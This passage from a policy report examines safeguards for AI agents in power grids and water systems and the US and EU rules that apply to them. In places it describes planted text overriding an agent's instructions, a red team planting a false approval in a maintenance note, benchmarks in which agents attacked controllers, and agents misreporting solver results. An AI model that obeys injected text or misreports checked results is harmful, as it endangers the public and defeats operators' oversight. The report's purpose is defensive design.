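| One-way data transfer | The command has no route into the control network | The plant has another connection |
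| Solver check | Software refuses, because line 1 would be overloaded | The readings or records are wrong |
| Human approval | An operator rejects the command | There is no time to think, or there are too many alarms |
| Interlocks and relays | A relay disconnects the overloaded line | The town loses power |
| Safety instrumented system | A factory that loses power shuts down safely | Production stops, or an attacker has disabled the system |
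| Reversion to ordinary control | Operators disconnect the agent and carry on without it | The harm has already happened, or nobody remembers how |

The first two barriers prevent the agent from sending any command, so a utility that wants an agent to switch lines has to give them up and rely on the others.

### Keeping the agent away from the controls

Rojas and colleagues divide an agent's tools into read tools, which fetch or calculate information, and write tools, which change something, for example by sending a control command. An agent with only read tools can recommend opening line 2 but can't open it. CISA and its partners describe a similar arrangement in which software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance can read the plant's data but can't change anything.

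The utility has to enforce this limit through the agent's account and network connections. An instruction such as "never switch a line" isn't enough, because planted text might override it. The agent also shouldn't use an engineer's account, which may have permission to send commands. CISA and its partners advise giving AI its own identity in the logs, which would help investigators tell whether a person or an agent took an action.

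One-way data transfer is a stricter barrier. It is commonly done with a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant's side of a fibre and only a receiver on the other side, so no signal can travel back. An intruder who took over the agent's computer couldn't use this connection to open the line, even with stolen passwords. The joint guidance favours designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no permanent connection into the OT network.

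However, a data diode protects only one route. The plant may also have a remote connection for a vendor, or an engineer may bring in an infected laptop. Outgoing data can also help an attacker, as live readings helped the agents in PLCBench. And a bad command can still reach the equipment if an operator reads "open line 2" in the agent's report and does it.

These two barriers barely limit an agent that only runs studies, because it doesn't need to send commands, but they would rule out an agent that adjusts the water company's pumps overnight.

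### Calculating what the command would do

Now suppose the utility lets the agent send switching commands, but only through software that first calculates their effect. For two identical lines, the calculation is simple:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Flow now | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Flow after opening line 2 | 120 MW | 0 MW |

Line 1 would exceed its limit by 20 megawatts, so the software blocks the command. Late at night, when each line carries only 40 megawatts, opening one would put 80 megawatts on the other, and the software would allow it. A fixed list of permitted commands would have to either allow the command in both situations or block it in both.

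On a real grid, power takes many routes, and a solver has to work out the new flows from the power-flow equations. Language models are bad at estimating these flows on their own. When Rojas and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do so for a 118-bus test grid, its average error was 99 megawatts per line. With a solver, the average error was 0.0025 megawatts.

The software from Rojas and colleagues checks the grid's limits and also compares the numbers in the agent's answer with the solver's, because an agent can misreport a correct result. They call reporting a failed check openly, instead of quietly repairing the answer, "safe failure." A message that line 1 would carry 120 megawatts against a limit of 100, for example, shows the operator that the flow has to fall by 20 megawatts before a crew can work on line 2.

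The software can still approve a dangerous command if its information is wrong. If an attacker made the meters show 45 megawatts on each line, the solver would calculate that line 1 would carry 90 and allow the command, although the line would actually carry 120. Simulations by Rafy and Xia showed that outdated records can have the same effect. Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted solver isn't infallible, but they trust it because its assumptions are explicit and engineers can check its results.

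The software also checks only the limits programmed into it. If it let the agent open line 2 at night, line 1 would be within its limit, but a lightning strike on line 1 would then black out the town. The software would miss this risk if it checked only the flows after line 2 opened, without contingency analysis. Before the Iberian blackout, the operators' agreed steps for calming the power swings also raised the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* treats this as a warning to look for unintended consequences in established procedures. A check on line loading alone would have allowed those steps, because they reduced the loading.

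Refusing a command isn't always safe. If a fire were burning under line 2, leaving the line live could endanger the firefighters. Operators therefore need a way to override the refusal, and the utility has to make sure the agent can't use the override.

### Asking a person to approve

An operator can catch mistakes that the solver can't. They might know that the maintenance crew is working elsewhere today, or that the work order has the wrong date. CISA and its partners list this knowledge of context as a benefit of human approval, and add that making decisions keeps operators in practice.

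But some events happen too fast for anyone to approve a response. In the Iberian blackout, operators had no time to connect the remaining shunt reactors by hand. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, found that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such equipment.

People made every switching decision in the blackout, and the expert panel that investigated it recommended automatic control of the reactors. ENTSO-E notes that the technology for its recommendations already exists, although grid operators don't have to follow them. A simple voltage rule can switch a reactor, and engineers can test such a rule in advance, so none of this is an argument for putting a language model in charge.

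Approval also works badly when operators see too many warnings. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a month, of which 5 are dangerous. Warning software catches 4 of the 5 but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the safe proposals:

$$\frac{\text{real warnings}}{\text{all warnings}} = \frac{4}{4 + 0.05 \times 995} \approx 7\%$$

The operator gets about 54 warnings, and 50 of them are false. Over a few months, ignoring a warning will have been right more than nine times in ten. For half the warnings to be real, the software would have to flag only 0.4% of safe proposals. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous proposals are rare, so a utility should check how often warnings are right as well as how many dangers the software catches. CISA and its partners similarly advise comparing false alarms with the number of real problems.

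An operator may also see the same false readings as the agent. If the screen shows 45 megawatts on each line, opening one looks reasonable, so even a careful operator will approve it. The joint guidance suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading, or what they can see and hear at the machine. These checks take too long to do for 1,000 proposals a month.

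Human approval could be more useful if a utility asked for it less often. Where AI is changing control logic, the joint guidance suggests involving a person when certain events occur, such as a value crossing a safety threshold or two sensors disagreeing. The operator could then concentrate on a few decisions that are hard to reverse and leave enough time to think.

The solver should run again after the operator approves a command, immediately before the command goes out, and an approval should expire after a few minutes. Suppose a command to open line 2 passes the solver's check at five in the morning, when each line carries 40 megawatts, and the operator approves it at seven, when each carries 60. Both decisions were reasonable, but the command would now overload line 1.

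### Interlocks and relays

A command that gets through reaches the substation, where an interlock may block it. An interlock prevents equipment from operating in an unsafe order or state. For example, engineers use simple switches called disconnectors to isolate a line for maintenance. Opening one while a large current is flowing can create a dangerous electric arc, so an interlock keeps it closed until the circuit breaker has stopped the current.

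The interlock probably won't stop the agent from opening the breaker, because the breaker can safely interrupt the current. Interlocks are good at preventing local dangers like the arc, but they usually have no information about a line elsewhere that is about to overload.

Line 1 now carries 120 megawatts, so it heats up, stretches and sags towards the ground. It can often withstand this for a while, which gives the operators some time to reconnect line 2 or reduce the flow. If they don't, a protective relay may disconnect line 1 to prevent damage, leaving the town without electricity.

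Protective relays can therefore make a blackout larger even when they work correctly, as happened in Spain. Some power stations there also disconnected too early. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that some protective devices were set to disconnect plants at voltages below the level the rules required them to tolerate. Others acted instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage rise pass.

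The panel recommended checking these settings and investigating every unexpected disconnection, including those on ordinary days. This is cheap compared with building new lines, and it may reveal a bad setting before an emergency. It would also help against attackers, because many modern relays are small computers, and an intruder who changes a relay's settings can make it contribute to a blackout. Rojas and colleagues say their agents haven't tried to coordinate protective devices.

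### Shutting a process down safely

Transmission lines don't usually have a safety instrumented system, but a chemical works in the town might. When the power fails, the pump that cools one of its reactors stops. The safety system, which has a backup power supply, closes the valve that feeds the reactor, so the reaction dies down and nobody is hurt. Engineers often fit such a valve with a spring that closes it if the safety system itself loses power.

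The safety system works equally well whether a storm, an attack or an agent's mistake caused the power failure. But it prevents only the dangers its designers considered. It also can't keep the factory running, and the shutdown may mean losing a week's production.

A safety system must be separate from the control system to be useful, and the protective logic in PLCBench wasn't. Even a separate system can be compromised, as the Triton attack showed. A company should be especially careful about connecting an AI agent to its safety system, even to collect data, because the connection might give an intruder a way in.

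### Running without the agent

Reversion means going back to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. CISA and its partners advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds that trigger reversion. They also suggest asking vendors for AI features that customers can turn off. At the water company, reversion could be easy because the PLC can go back to its original set points, which would keep the tank full at a slightly higher pumping cost.

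A utility might remove the grid agent's permission to send commands after the solver has refused three in an hour. This would catch an agent that had started to make obvious mistakes. It would miss an agent whose false readings kept every command within the limits, because there would be no refusals to count. Reversion also can't repair equipment, so it is most useful when the first bad commands do little harm.

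Manual control requires people who know how to run the equipment. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA), under the heading "Recover the Lost Art of Manual Operations", describe water utilities working out the procedures and resources they would need to run a plant without automation. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) presents a fictional small utility whose staff may have to drive one to two hours to reach a pumping station. The utility plans to control its stations through the cloud, partly to save these trips, but insists that staff stay familiar with manual operation.

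That promise may be hard to keep if the savings come from employing fewer people. If three workers split twelve stations evenly and the drive to each station takes 90 minutes, the last stations wait about six hours. A full tank might last that long, but with one worker the last station would wait 18 hours.

The restoration of the Spanish grid shows how difficult a rarely used procedure can be. Engineers in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, failed to restart the grid from local power stations and had to wait for power from their neighbours. Some local network companies and power stations also lost voice communication. The panel recommended realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, along with phones and data links that work for 24 hours without the public network. A utility that relies on an AI agent could hold a similar exercise by turning it off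 for a day.

### Making the worst outcome physically impossible

Several barriers can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the solver check and the operator each miss one dangerous command in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous command in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same meters and an attacker falsifies the readings, almost every dangerous command may get through. Adding another check that uses those meters wouldn't help much.

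Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method that starts from this problem, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, describes how researchers there spent years finding flaws in energy systems and concluded that nobody could fix them all. They began work on CCE in 2016 with 300,000 dollars. The method assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network, and then asks how to prevent the worst results. It has four steps:

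1. Choose the functions that must not fail, and the events that would be most harmful.
2. Trace which equipment, software, suppliers and people those functions depend on.
3. Work out how an attacker would cause each event, and what information they would need.
4. Remove or disrupt the digital routes to those events.

In *CCE Phase 4*, which covers the fourth step, Miller and Freeman (2020) reserve the word "protection" for something that makes an event impossible to cause through a computer. Anything that helps the company notice an attack, respond to it or recover from it is a "mitigation". Their example of a protection is a float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when a tank gets too full. Even with complete control of the PLC, an intruder or an AI agent could not then make the tank overflow.

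Similar protections exist for other dangers. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* cites an example from the US national strategy for this kind of engineering. Treatment works add small amounts of lye, a corrosive chemical, to water. If the pipe from the lye tank is only wide enough for twice the normal dose, no command can deliver ten times as much. The APWA slides suggest a pressure switch after each pump to keep water mains from bursting. This may be a weaker protection than the float switch because it is wired to the pump's controller. If that controller is programmable, an intruder might be able to make it ignore the switch.

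In Wright and Lampe's exercise, the utility's ideal control would depend on physics, have no digital or network connection, and work alongside the existing protections. Staff would be able to check it without a computer. The utility also has to consider cost, because it would need one at every pumping station.

The physical solution would be to build each of the two transmission lines to carry at least 120 megawatts. Opening one line would then not overload the other, whether the command came from an agent, an attacker or a tired operator. Grid engineers already design much of the network to survive the loss of any one line, for reasons unrelated to hacking. But higher-capacity lines are expensive, and an attacker could still black out the town by opening both.

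A float switch has the same kind of limit. It prevents an overflow, but it can't stop an intruder from turning the pump off and letting the tank run dry. The company has to decide which outcome is worse. Wright and Lampe's utility would accept less than a day without service but not damage to essential equipment, so it would protect the pumps first. Miller and Freeman add that a protection may be impossible or too expensive, and that any design change can introduce new risks. A float switch that sticks, for instance, could leave the town without water.

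Oberhaus reports that a trial with the utility Florida Power and Light changed how the company ran its digital systems. In another project, the team examined thousands of miles of a gas company's pipelines and narrowed the main danger to a few compressor stations and digital devices. The US government has spent more than 40 million dollars on the programme since 2018. However, Oberhaus was writing for the laboratory, and he gives no figures for attacks prevented or losses avoided, which would be hard to produce because there is no record of an overflow that didn't happen.

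Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, is less enthusiastic. He thinks the method is most useful to organisations that are new to industrial security or want its brand and documented rigour. He recommends that more experienced organisations add cyberattacks to an ordinary process hazard analysis, in which engineers go through a plant and ask what could go wrong at each point. He criticises the formal method, but he also wants companies to start with the worst events an attack could cause. A small water company could probably identify those events in an afternoon with the people who run its pumps.

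### Flaws found in minutes and fixed over months

Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy claims in Power Magazine that AI can find and exploit a software flaw within 15 minutes, while critical infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He gives no source for either figure, and his company sells industrial security services. Fifteen minutes is probably close to an attacker's best case, and an unfamiliar controller would probably take longer. But attackers can still move faster than defenders, because a plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can install a fix.

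Faster attacks directly affect such a plant less than they affect an office. If the plant installs fixes once a year and flaws become public at random times, each flaw stays open for six months on average. If attackers used to need a month to exploit a flaw, the plant was exposed for about five months, and if they now need 15 minutes, it is exposed for six. An office that updates its laptops within two weeks used to be safe from those attackers and now isn't. Intruders often enter through the office, so the plant's risk rises as well.

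The number of flaws may matter more. If a plant's engineers can test 10 fixes a month and AI increases the number arriving from 10 to 15, they will have a backlog of 60 after a year. Simonovich expects that many suppliers will concentrate on their newer products and stop supporting old ones, so some equipment will never get a fix. AI can also help suppliers find and repair flaws, but it can't give a power station more shutdowns in which to install the fixes.

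Until a fix is in place, operators can make the flaw harder to reach and limit what an attacker could do with it. Simonovich's recommendations include these:

- Use firewalls and separate network zones, so that few computers can connect to the vulnerable device.
- Let computers run only programs on an approved list.
- Give each account only the permissions it needs.
- Keep an inventory of equipment, and monitor the network for unusual activity.
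- Regularly save copies of the system in a known good state.

The law already requires some operators to take some of these measures. None of them removes the flaw. For example, if a firewall lets only the SCADA server connect to a PLC, an intruder who takes over that server can still reach the PLC.

A company that can't install every fix at once can use the list of worst outcomes to decide the order. A flaw in the controller that doses a dangerous chemical should be fixed before one in the controller for the car-park lights, even if the lighting flaw is technically more severe. The list also shows which physical protections to test while the digital ones are weak. An engineer can lift the tank's float switch by hand to see whether the pump stops. If it does, a flaw in the PLC's software can't make the tank overflow.

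## What must operators do to make these systems withstand attack?

American and European law requires many operators to protect their control systems, but most of it predates AI agents. The most specific advice on AI in operational technology is voluntary. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose rules for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027.

An agent that sends commands to equipment usually falls under the same security rules as other control software. An advisory agent, like the one that recommends set points to the water company's staff, sends no commands to the pumps, so whether a law covers it depends on how that law defines the systems an operator must protect.

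### Voluntary advice on AI in plants

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks in a plant, and train staff to question its output.
2. Check that AI suits the job. An established tool may do it just as well with less risk.
3. Make named people responsible for the AI, and test and audit it.
4. Build in human oversight and a way to carry on when the AI fails.

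The guidance illustrates the second principle with an imaginary company that wants AI to predict when a generator will break down. Before buying anything, the company writes down its targets for the AI: 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also limits how much network capacity the AI may use. A company with such figures can tell when the AI isn't working and has grounds to remove it. The agencies leave each operator to choose its own thresholds for reverting to a system without AI.

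The agencies recommend testing the AI in simple simulations, then in realistic ones, including some with hardware in the loop, before it is used in a working plant. They also recommend regular red-teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses. At the water company, a red team might plant a false approval in a maintenance note and see whether the agent acts on it. The guidance doesn't specify how often to do this or how many failures are acceptable. A fixed set of old attacks probably wouldn't be enough, since new ones worked far more often in NRT-Bench.

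Operators should also demand information from their suppliers, such as where the AI model runs and which software components it contains. A supplier that discovers its AI can give improper advice should tell its customers. A large power company can write these requirements into a contract, but a town with one pump house may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

In a table of risks in the same document, the agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They define safety as physical safety, so the warning clearly applies to a model that decides when to shut down a chlorine system. It is less clear whether it applies to a model that tells an operator the system is safe to keep running, because the operator formally makes that decision but may be relying entirely on the model.

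The guidance ends with a disclaimer that it doesn't "impose requirements" and that any action under it is voluntary. A utility could therefore let a language model make safety decisions without breaking any rule in the document, although it might break other laws. A court or an insurer might still ask why the utility had ignored the advice.

The agencies also admit that operators have little other guidance to follow. International technical standards for AI are mostly written for office settings. AI decisions can be hard to trace in an audit, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require. The agencies consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's reasoning are good enough for OT.

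### Zero trust in a plant

In April 2026, US agencies published a second voluntary guide, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA wrote with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. In a zero trust system, every request is checked for identity and permission, even if it comes from a user or device already inside the network, and the designers assume that an intruder has already got in.

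Office versions of zero trust can be dangerous in a plant, and the guide calls applying them wholesale "neither reasonable nor feasible". Much of its advice is about how to adapt them:

| Office practice | Danger in a plant | Advice in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the network to find every device | The scan may knock an old device offline | Listen to existing traffic instead |
| Shut out anyone who can't prove their identity | An operator can't act in an emergency | Keep emergency accounts and log their use closely |
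| Encrypt every message | Encryption adds delay, and an expired certificate can stop operations | Give priority to digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and encrypt traffic that enters or leaves the control network |
| Install fixes at once | The process has to stop | Wait for planned maintenance unless an attack is a greater danger, and isolate the device until then |
| Disconnect an infected computer | The operator may lose control of the process | Decide in advance with engineers what staff may disconnect |

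The guide advises companies to keep separate login systems for the office and the plant, so that an intruder who takes over the office system doesn't also gain access to the plant. Anyone connecting from outside should go through a single guarded computer, known as a jump host, and prove their identity in more than one way. Where possible, a contractor's access should last only as long as the job.

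The guide isn't about AI, but its recommendation to set read and write permissions for individual data points within a PLC would suit agents well. The water company could let its agent read a tank's depth and change the tank's two set points, but not change anything else. An intruder who took over the agent could then choose bad set points but couldn't alter the rest of the PLC's logic. The company would also have to keep the agent from using the emergency accounts, which exist to bypass such limits.

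Some of these measures are expensive. The guide says that tools for tracking equipment can cost too much to install on every part of a network, and suggests starting with the largest or most important parts. A company that can't afford a test system for trying out fixes should ask the supplier how it tested those fixes. CISA offers a free program, Malcolm, for analysing network traffic, but using it requires someone who can interpret the results.

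### What IEC 62443 adds

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides the work between the operator, the company that installs the system and the manufacturers of its parts, with separate requirements for each. The operator groups its equipment into zones that need similar protection and identifies the connections between them, called conduits. It then chooses a target level for each zone according to the attacker it wants to keep out:

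| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody who causes harm by accident or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and general computing skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

The levels let a buyer put precise requirements in a contract. The water company can ask for a pump controller that meets the requirements of level 2, rather than a "secure" one. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes them binding. They also fit with zero trust. The CISA guide aligns with them, and *Zero Trust in OT*, a blog post by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, cites a 2024 paper by the International Society of Automation that shows how the standards can serve zero-trust aims.

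AI makes it harder to choose a level, because levels 2 and 3 differ partly in how much the attacker knows about industrial systems. The intruder in Monterrey showed little sign of such knowledge, but Claude still identified the industrial gateway as a target. A company that chose level 2 because local criminals knew nothing about PLCs should probably reconsider.

The security levels also don't measure whether an agent makes good decisions. An agent could have a strong password, run in a well-guarded zone and use an encrypted connection, and still recommend opening the wrong line.

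### NERC CIP: binding rules for the American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and the transmission network. These Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. The standards mostly don't apply to the local networks that deliver power to homes.

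FERC approved the first CIP standards in 2008, long before utilities had language-model agents. FERC describes the standards as results-based because they leave the choice of technology to the company. So the standards don't ban AI agents, and a company can't argue that an agent is exempt because it is new.

Whether an agent counts as protected equipment depends largely on a time limit in NERC's glossary. A device counts if its failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open transmission lines would clearly qualify. An advisory agent might also qualify if operators act on its recommendations straight away, since bad advice could cause an overload within minutes. An agent that studies whether the grid could supply a data centre in 2029 would not qualify.

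The planning agent might still fall under other CIP rules because of the information it holds. If its files include network diagrams that would help an intruder get into protected systems, the company has to protect them. *Grid Transformation*, published by Texas RE, which oversees compliance in much of Texas, lists two standards for such information in the cloud, one on protecting it and one on controlling who has access to it.

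Companies must also verify at least every 15 months that user accounts have the correct privileges and that those privileges are necessary, which would help limit an agent's permissions. An agent that received too much access the day after a review could keep it for over a year. Slides presented with Ramlatchan (2026), in *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability Priorities and Current Focus Areas*, suggest quarterly reviews as one way for a small company to do better than the minimum.

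### An accidental barrier to AI in the cloud

The standards classify equipment as high, medium or low impact and set more requirements for the higher categories. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, the standards' drafters never considered that a company might run these systems off its own site. In their slides, Ramlatchan and his FERC colleagues warn companies to understand the standards' limitations before running high- or medium-impact systems in the cloud.

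This matters for AI because the strongest language models run in their developers' data centres. A utility that gave such a model control of medium-impact equipment would have to show that a data centre it neither owns nor staffs meets rules written for its own control room. This requirement is probably a serious obstacle to letting these models control the American grid, although nobody designed it as an AI safety rule. A smaller model on the utility's own computers would avoid the problem, but smaller models made more mistakes in engineering tests.

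Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a NERC proposal for a parallel "100-series" of standards that would be more flexible and better suited to the cloud. If NERC adopts it, utilities could find it easier to connect a cloud-based agent to their controls. NERC would then have to decide which agents may send commands, which the present rules largely do not address. NERC is already checking its standards against risks that include AI and cloud use, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026).

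### What changed in 2026

Most of the grid's protected systems are in the low-impact category, where the rules are lightest. Losing one small solar farm has little effect on the grid, but an attacker might disconnect many at once. Twenty 60-megawatt farms would total 1,200 megawatts, more than three times the first loss in the Spanish blackout. The attackers in Poland hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in one day.

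FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) deals with this danger. It approves a standard that adds three duties for low-impact sites with outside network connections:

- Check the identity of remote users.
- Protect passwords and other login information as they travel over the network.
- Detect malicious communications to and from the site.

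Two members of the public objected that this wasn't enough. Tammer Haddad argued that detecting an intruder does little good if the company doesn't have to respond. Michael Ravnitzky wanted mandatory deadlines for responding, and separate network zones or an equivalent protection. FERC replied that companies must already have a plan for responding to incidents, and it approved the standard unchanged. But a plan without a deadline may not help much, and FERC partly conceded this by encouraging NERC to address response times in future guidance.

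In 2025, FERC approved a standard that requires companies to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of more important sites, as well as at the edge. That should make it easier to spot a hijacked agent, because the agent is already past the firewall. FERC also told NERC to extend the monitoring to systems that control access from outside the protected network. A revised standard was up for adoption at NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) in June.

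A second order in March 2026 approved 11 revised standards that allow but don't require companies to use virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several separate ones. FERC (2026) expects virtualisation to improve security, for example by letting companies isolate programs from one another. Companies can adopt the revised standards from late November 2026, and the standards become mandatory in July 2028.

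The main dispute was about exceptions for equipment that can't do everything the standards require, such as satellite clocks and door control panels. Under the old rules, a company had to apply for an exception. NERC proposed to let companies decide for themselves, but FERC objected that nobody would know how many exceptions existed or why. FERC accepted the change on condition that NERC sets clear criteria, makes companies report each exception, and sends FERC a yearly summary. Companies must also protect the equipment in some other way.

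These conditions could matter for AI if, for example, a supplier's agent can't keep a record that the standards require. The utility might try to claim an exception, but it would have to report the exception and find another safeguard. The order doesn't settle the cloud question. The manufacturer GE Vernova asked FERC to address it, but FERC replied that it was outside the scope of the case.

NERC recognises gaps in its coverage. According to its roadmap, as quoted by the American Public Power Association, a "growing portion of operational technology" lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules. This includes smaller solar and wind sites and equipment that outside companies operate. The CIP standards also focus on protecting systems from intruders. A company could comply with all of them and still run an agent that opens the wrong line by mistake, although other reliability standards would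 apply to the result.

### Three European laws

The NIS 2 Directive imposes the broadest security duty in Europe. Operators in sectors such as energy, drinking water and waste water must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to the computer systems they use. The directive lists ten kinds of measure, including backups, supply-chain security, access control and staff training. Directors must approve the measures, and governments can hold them liable for failures. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

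NIS 2 covers the systems an operator uses for its operations or services, whether or not they control anything. An advisory agent at the water company would therefore be covered. But the directive doesn't specify which security measures are appropriate for an AI agent, so a lot will depend on national regulators. It generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in turnover, but a small waterworks is still covered if its government has identified it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

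The AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists several attacks they must resist, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The wording on inputs seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. The Act also requires human oversight.

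These duties were to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that a new law had postponed them, and for infrastructure they now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will mostly be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. That gives operators a reason to install an agent early, though replacing its language model with a newer one might count as a significant change.

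Whether the AI Act covers an agent depends more on its purpose than on how much freedom it has. The Act's introduction gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, so an AI that only warns the operator about burst pipes could be high-risk. An agent that runs the pumps all night to save money might not be, because its purpose isn't safety. However, the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could include the pump agent. Leaving it out would be odd, since it controls the equipment and is the more dangerous of the two. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether it is covered.

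Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the AI system. The operator has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and put competent people in charge of it. But an operator that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk task legally becomes the provider. If the water company used a general language model to decide when the water was safe to drink, the company would have to meet Article 15 itself.

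The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers. From 11 December 2027, connected hardware and software sold in the EU must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Manufacturers must also deal with security flaws for as long as they expect customers to use the product, and normally for at least five years. This should slowly reduce the use of unsupported equipment. A PLC bought in 2020 may still be running in 2035, and the Act doesn't cover it unless somebody substantially modifies it.

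An advisory agent that the water company buys as a program and installs would count as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. An agent that the company built for its own use wouldn't, and neither would most services that it reaches only through a website. The Act overlaps with the AI Act for high-risk AI products. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but it still has to meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

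| Law | Who has the main duty | Duty | Does it cover an advisory agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Bulk power companies | Protect systems against "compromise that could lead to misoperation or instability" | Yes, if bad advice could harm the grid within 15 minutes; otherwise perhaps only the information it holds |
| NIS 2 | Medium and large operators, and critical entities of any size | Take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures | Yes |
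| AI Act | The AI system's provider | Achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Only if it is a safety component |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | Ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" | Yes, if sold as a product |

The laws also require operators or manufacturers to report certain incidents, under separate rules and deadlines.

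### Can small utilities afford it?

FERC estimated that its new low-impact standard would affect 1,673 American companies, 406 of them small (up to 500 employees). Each small company would spend about $19,000 on implementing the standard and $14,938 on paperwork over three years, which represents 154 hours of work, for a total of $33,938. FERC doesn't consider this a significant burden.

That may be true for most of them, but smaller utilities would pay more per customer. A utility with 100,000 customers would pay about 34 cents for each, while one with 2,000 would pay about 17 dollars. The estimate also covers only one-time costs and paperwork. It doesn't appear to include wages for staff to watch for the malicious communications that the company now has to detect. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch day and night takes at least four full-time employees, and more to cover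 holidays.

Sharing the work would make it much cheaper. If 20 utilities shared a team of five, each would pay for a quarter of a person. Haddad proposed regional security centres of this kind and a federal task force to support small utilities. FERC declined to recommend the task force because it was outside the scope of the case. That may be procedurally correct, but it left the utilities to solve the problem themselves.

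Small companies often hire contractors instead. In their slides, Ramlatchan and colleagues remind power companies that they remain responsible for compliance when they use contractors, and should track the added risk. A contractor can divide the cost of good security among many customers, but can also repeat the same mistake at each of them. This kind of repeated mistake may have helped the attackers who hit American water systems in July 2026.

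American waterworks face far lighter federal rules than the grid does. A 2018 law requires waterworks that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to write an emergency plan. Braham, the Minnesota city whose water plant stopped in July, has fewer than 2,000 residents, so the law doesn't apply to it. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of waterworks. Three states and two water industry associations challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the requirement within months.

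Much of the help for small utilities has come from volunteers and companies. In 2023 Dragos began offering its monitoring software free to American utilities with less than 100 million dollars in yearly revenue. The offer may also win Dragos future customers. A utility with no security staff could struggle to use the software. In 2024, organisers of the hacker conference DEF CON started Project Franklin, which sends volunteers to help small waterworks. A volunteer can't watch a network every night, but can take a controller off the internet and replace its factory password in an afternoon. That would probably help a town like Braham more than rules written for a large power company.

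## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast?

The United States has written its incident reporting rules one sector at a time. A large power company has one hour to report a cyberattack that disrupts its most important control systems. A water utility has no federal duty to report a cyberattack itself, but it must warn customers if the water may be unsafe. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to cover most sectors, but it isn't in force yet.

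### The duties and their deadlines

Most of the rules below apply to the operator that suffers the incident. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, while Article 73 of the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to companies that develop AI. E-ISAC, which receives some of the reports, is a centre NERC runs to pass warnings between power companies. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

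| Rule, and who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008-6: bulk power companies | An attack that compromises or disrupts high- or medium-impact systems, or an attempt to compromise them | 1 hour after the company determines that an attack qualifies; end of the next day for attempts | E-ISAC and CISA | Yes |
| OE-417: electricity companies | Physical effects, such as losing 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes or cutting off over 50,000 customers for an hour; also attacks | 1 hour for the first example, 6 hours for the second | US Department of Energy | Yes |
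| EOP-004: bulk power companies | Physical effects, such as losing 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes (200 for smaller companies) | 24 hours or the end of the next working day, whichever is later | NERC | Yes |
| CIRCIA, as proposed: organisations in 16 sectors | A "substantial" cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened; 24 hours after paying | CISA | No |
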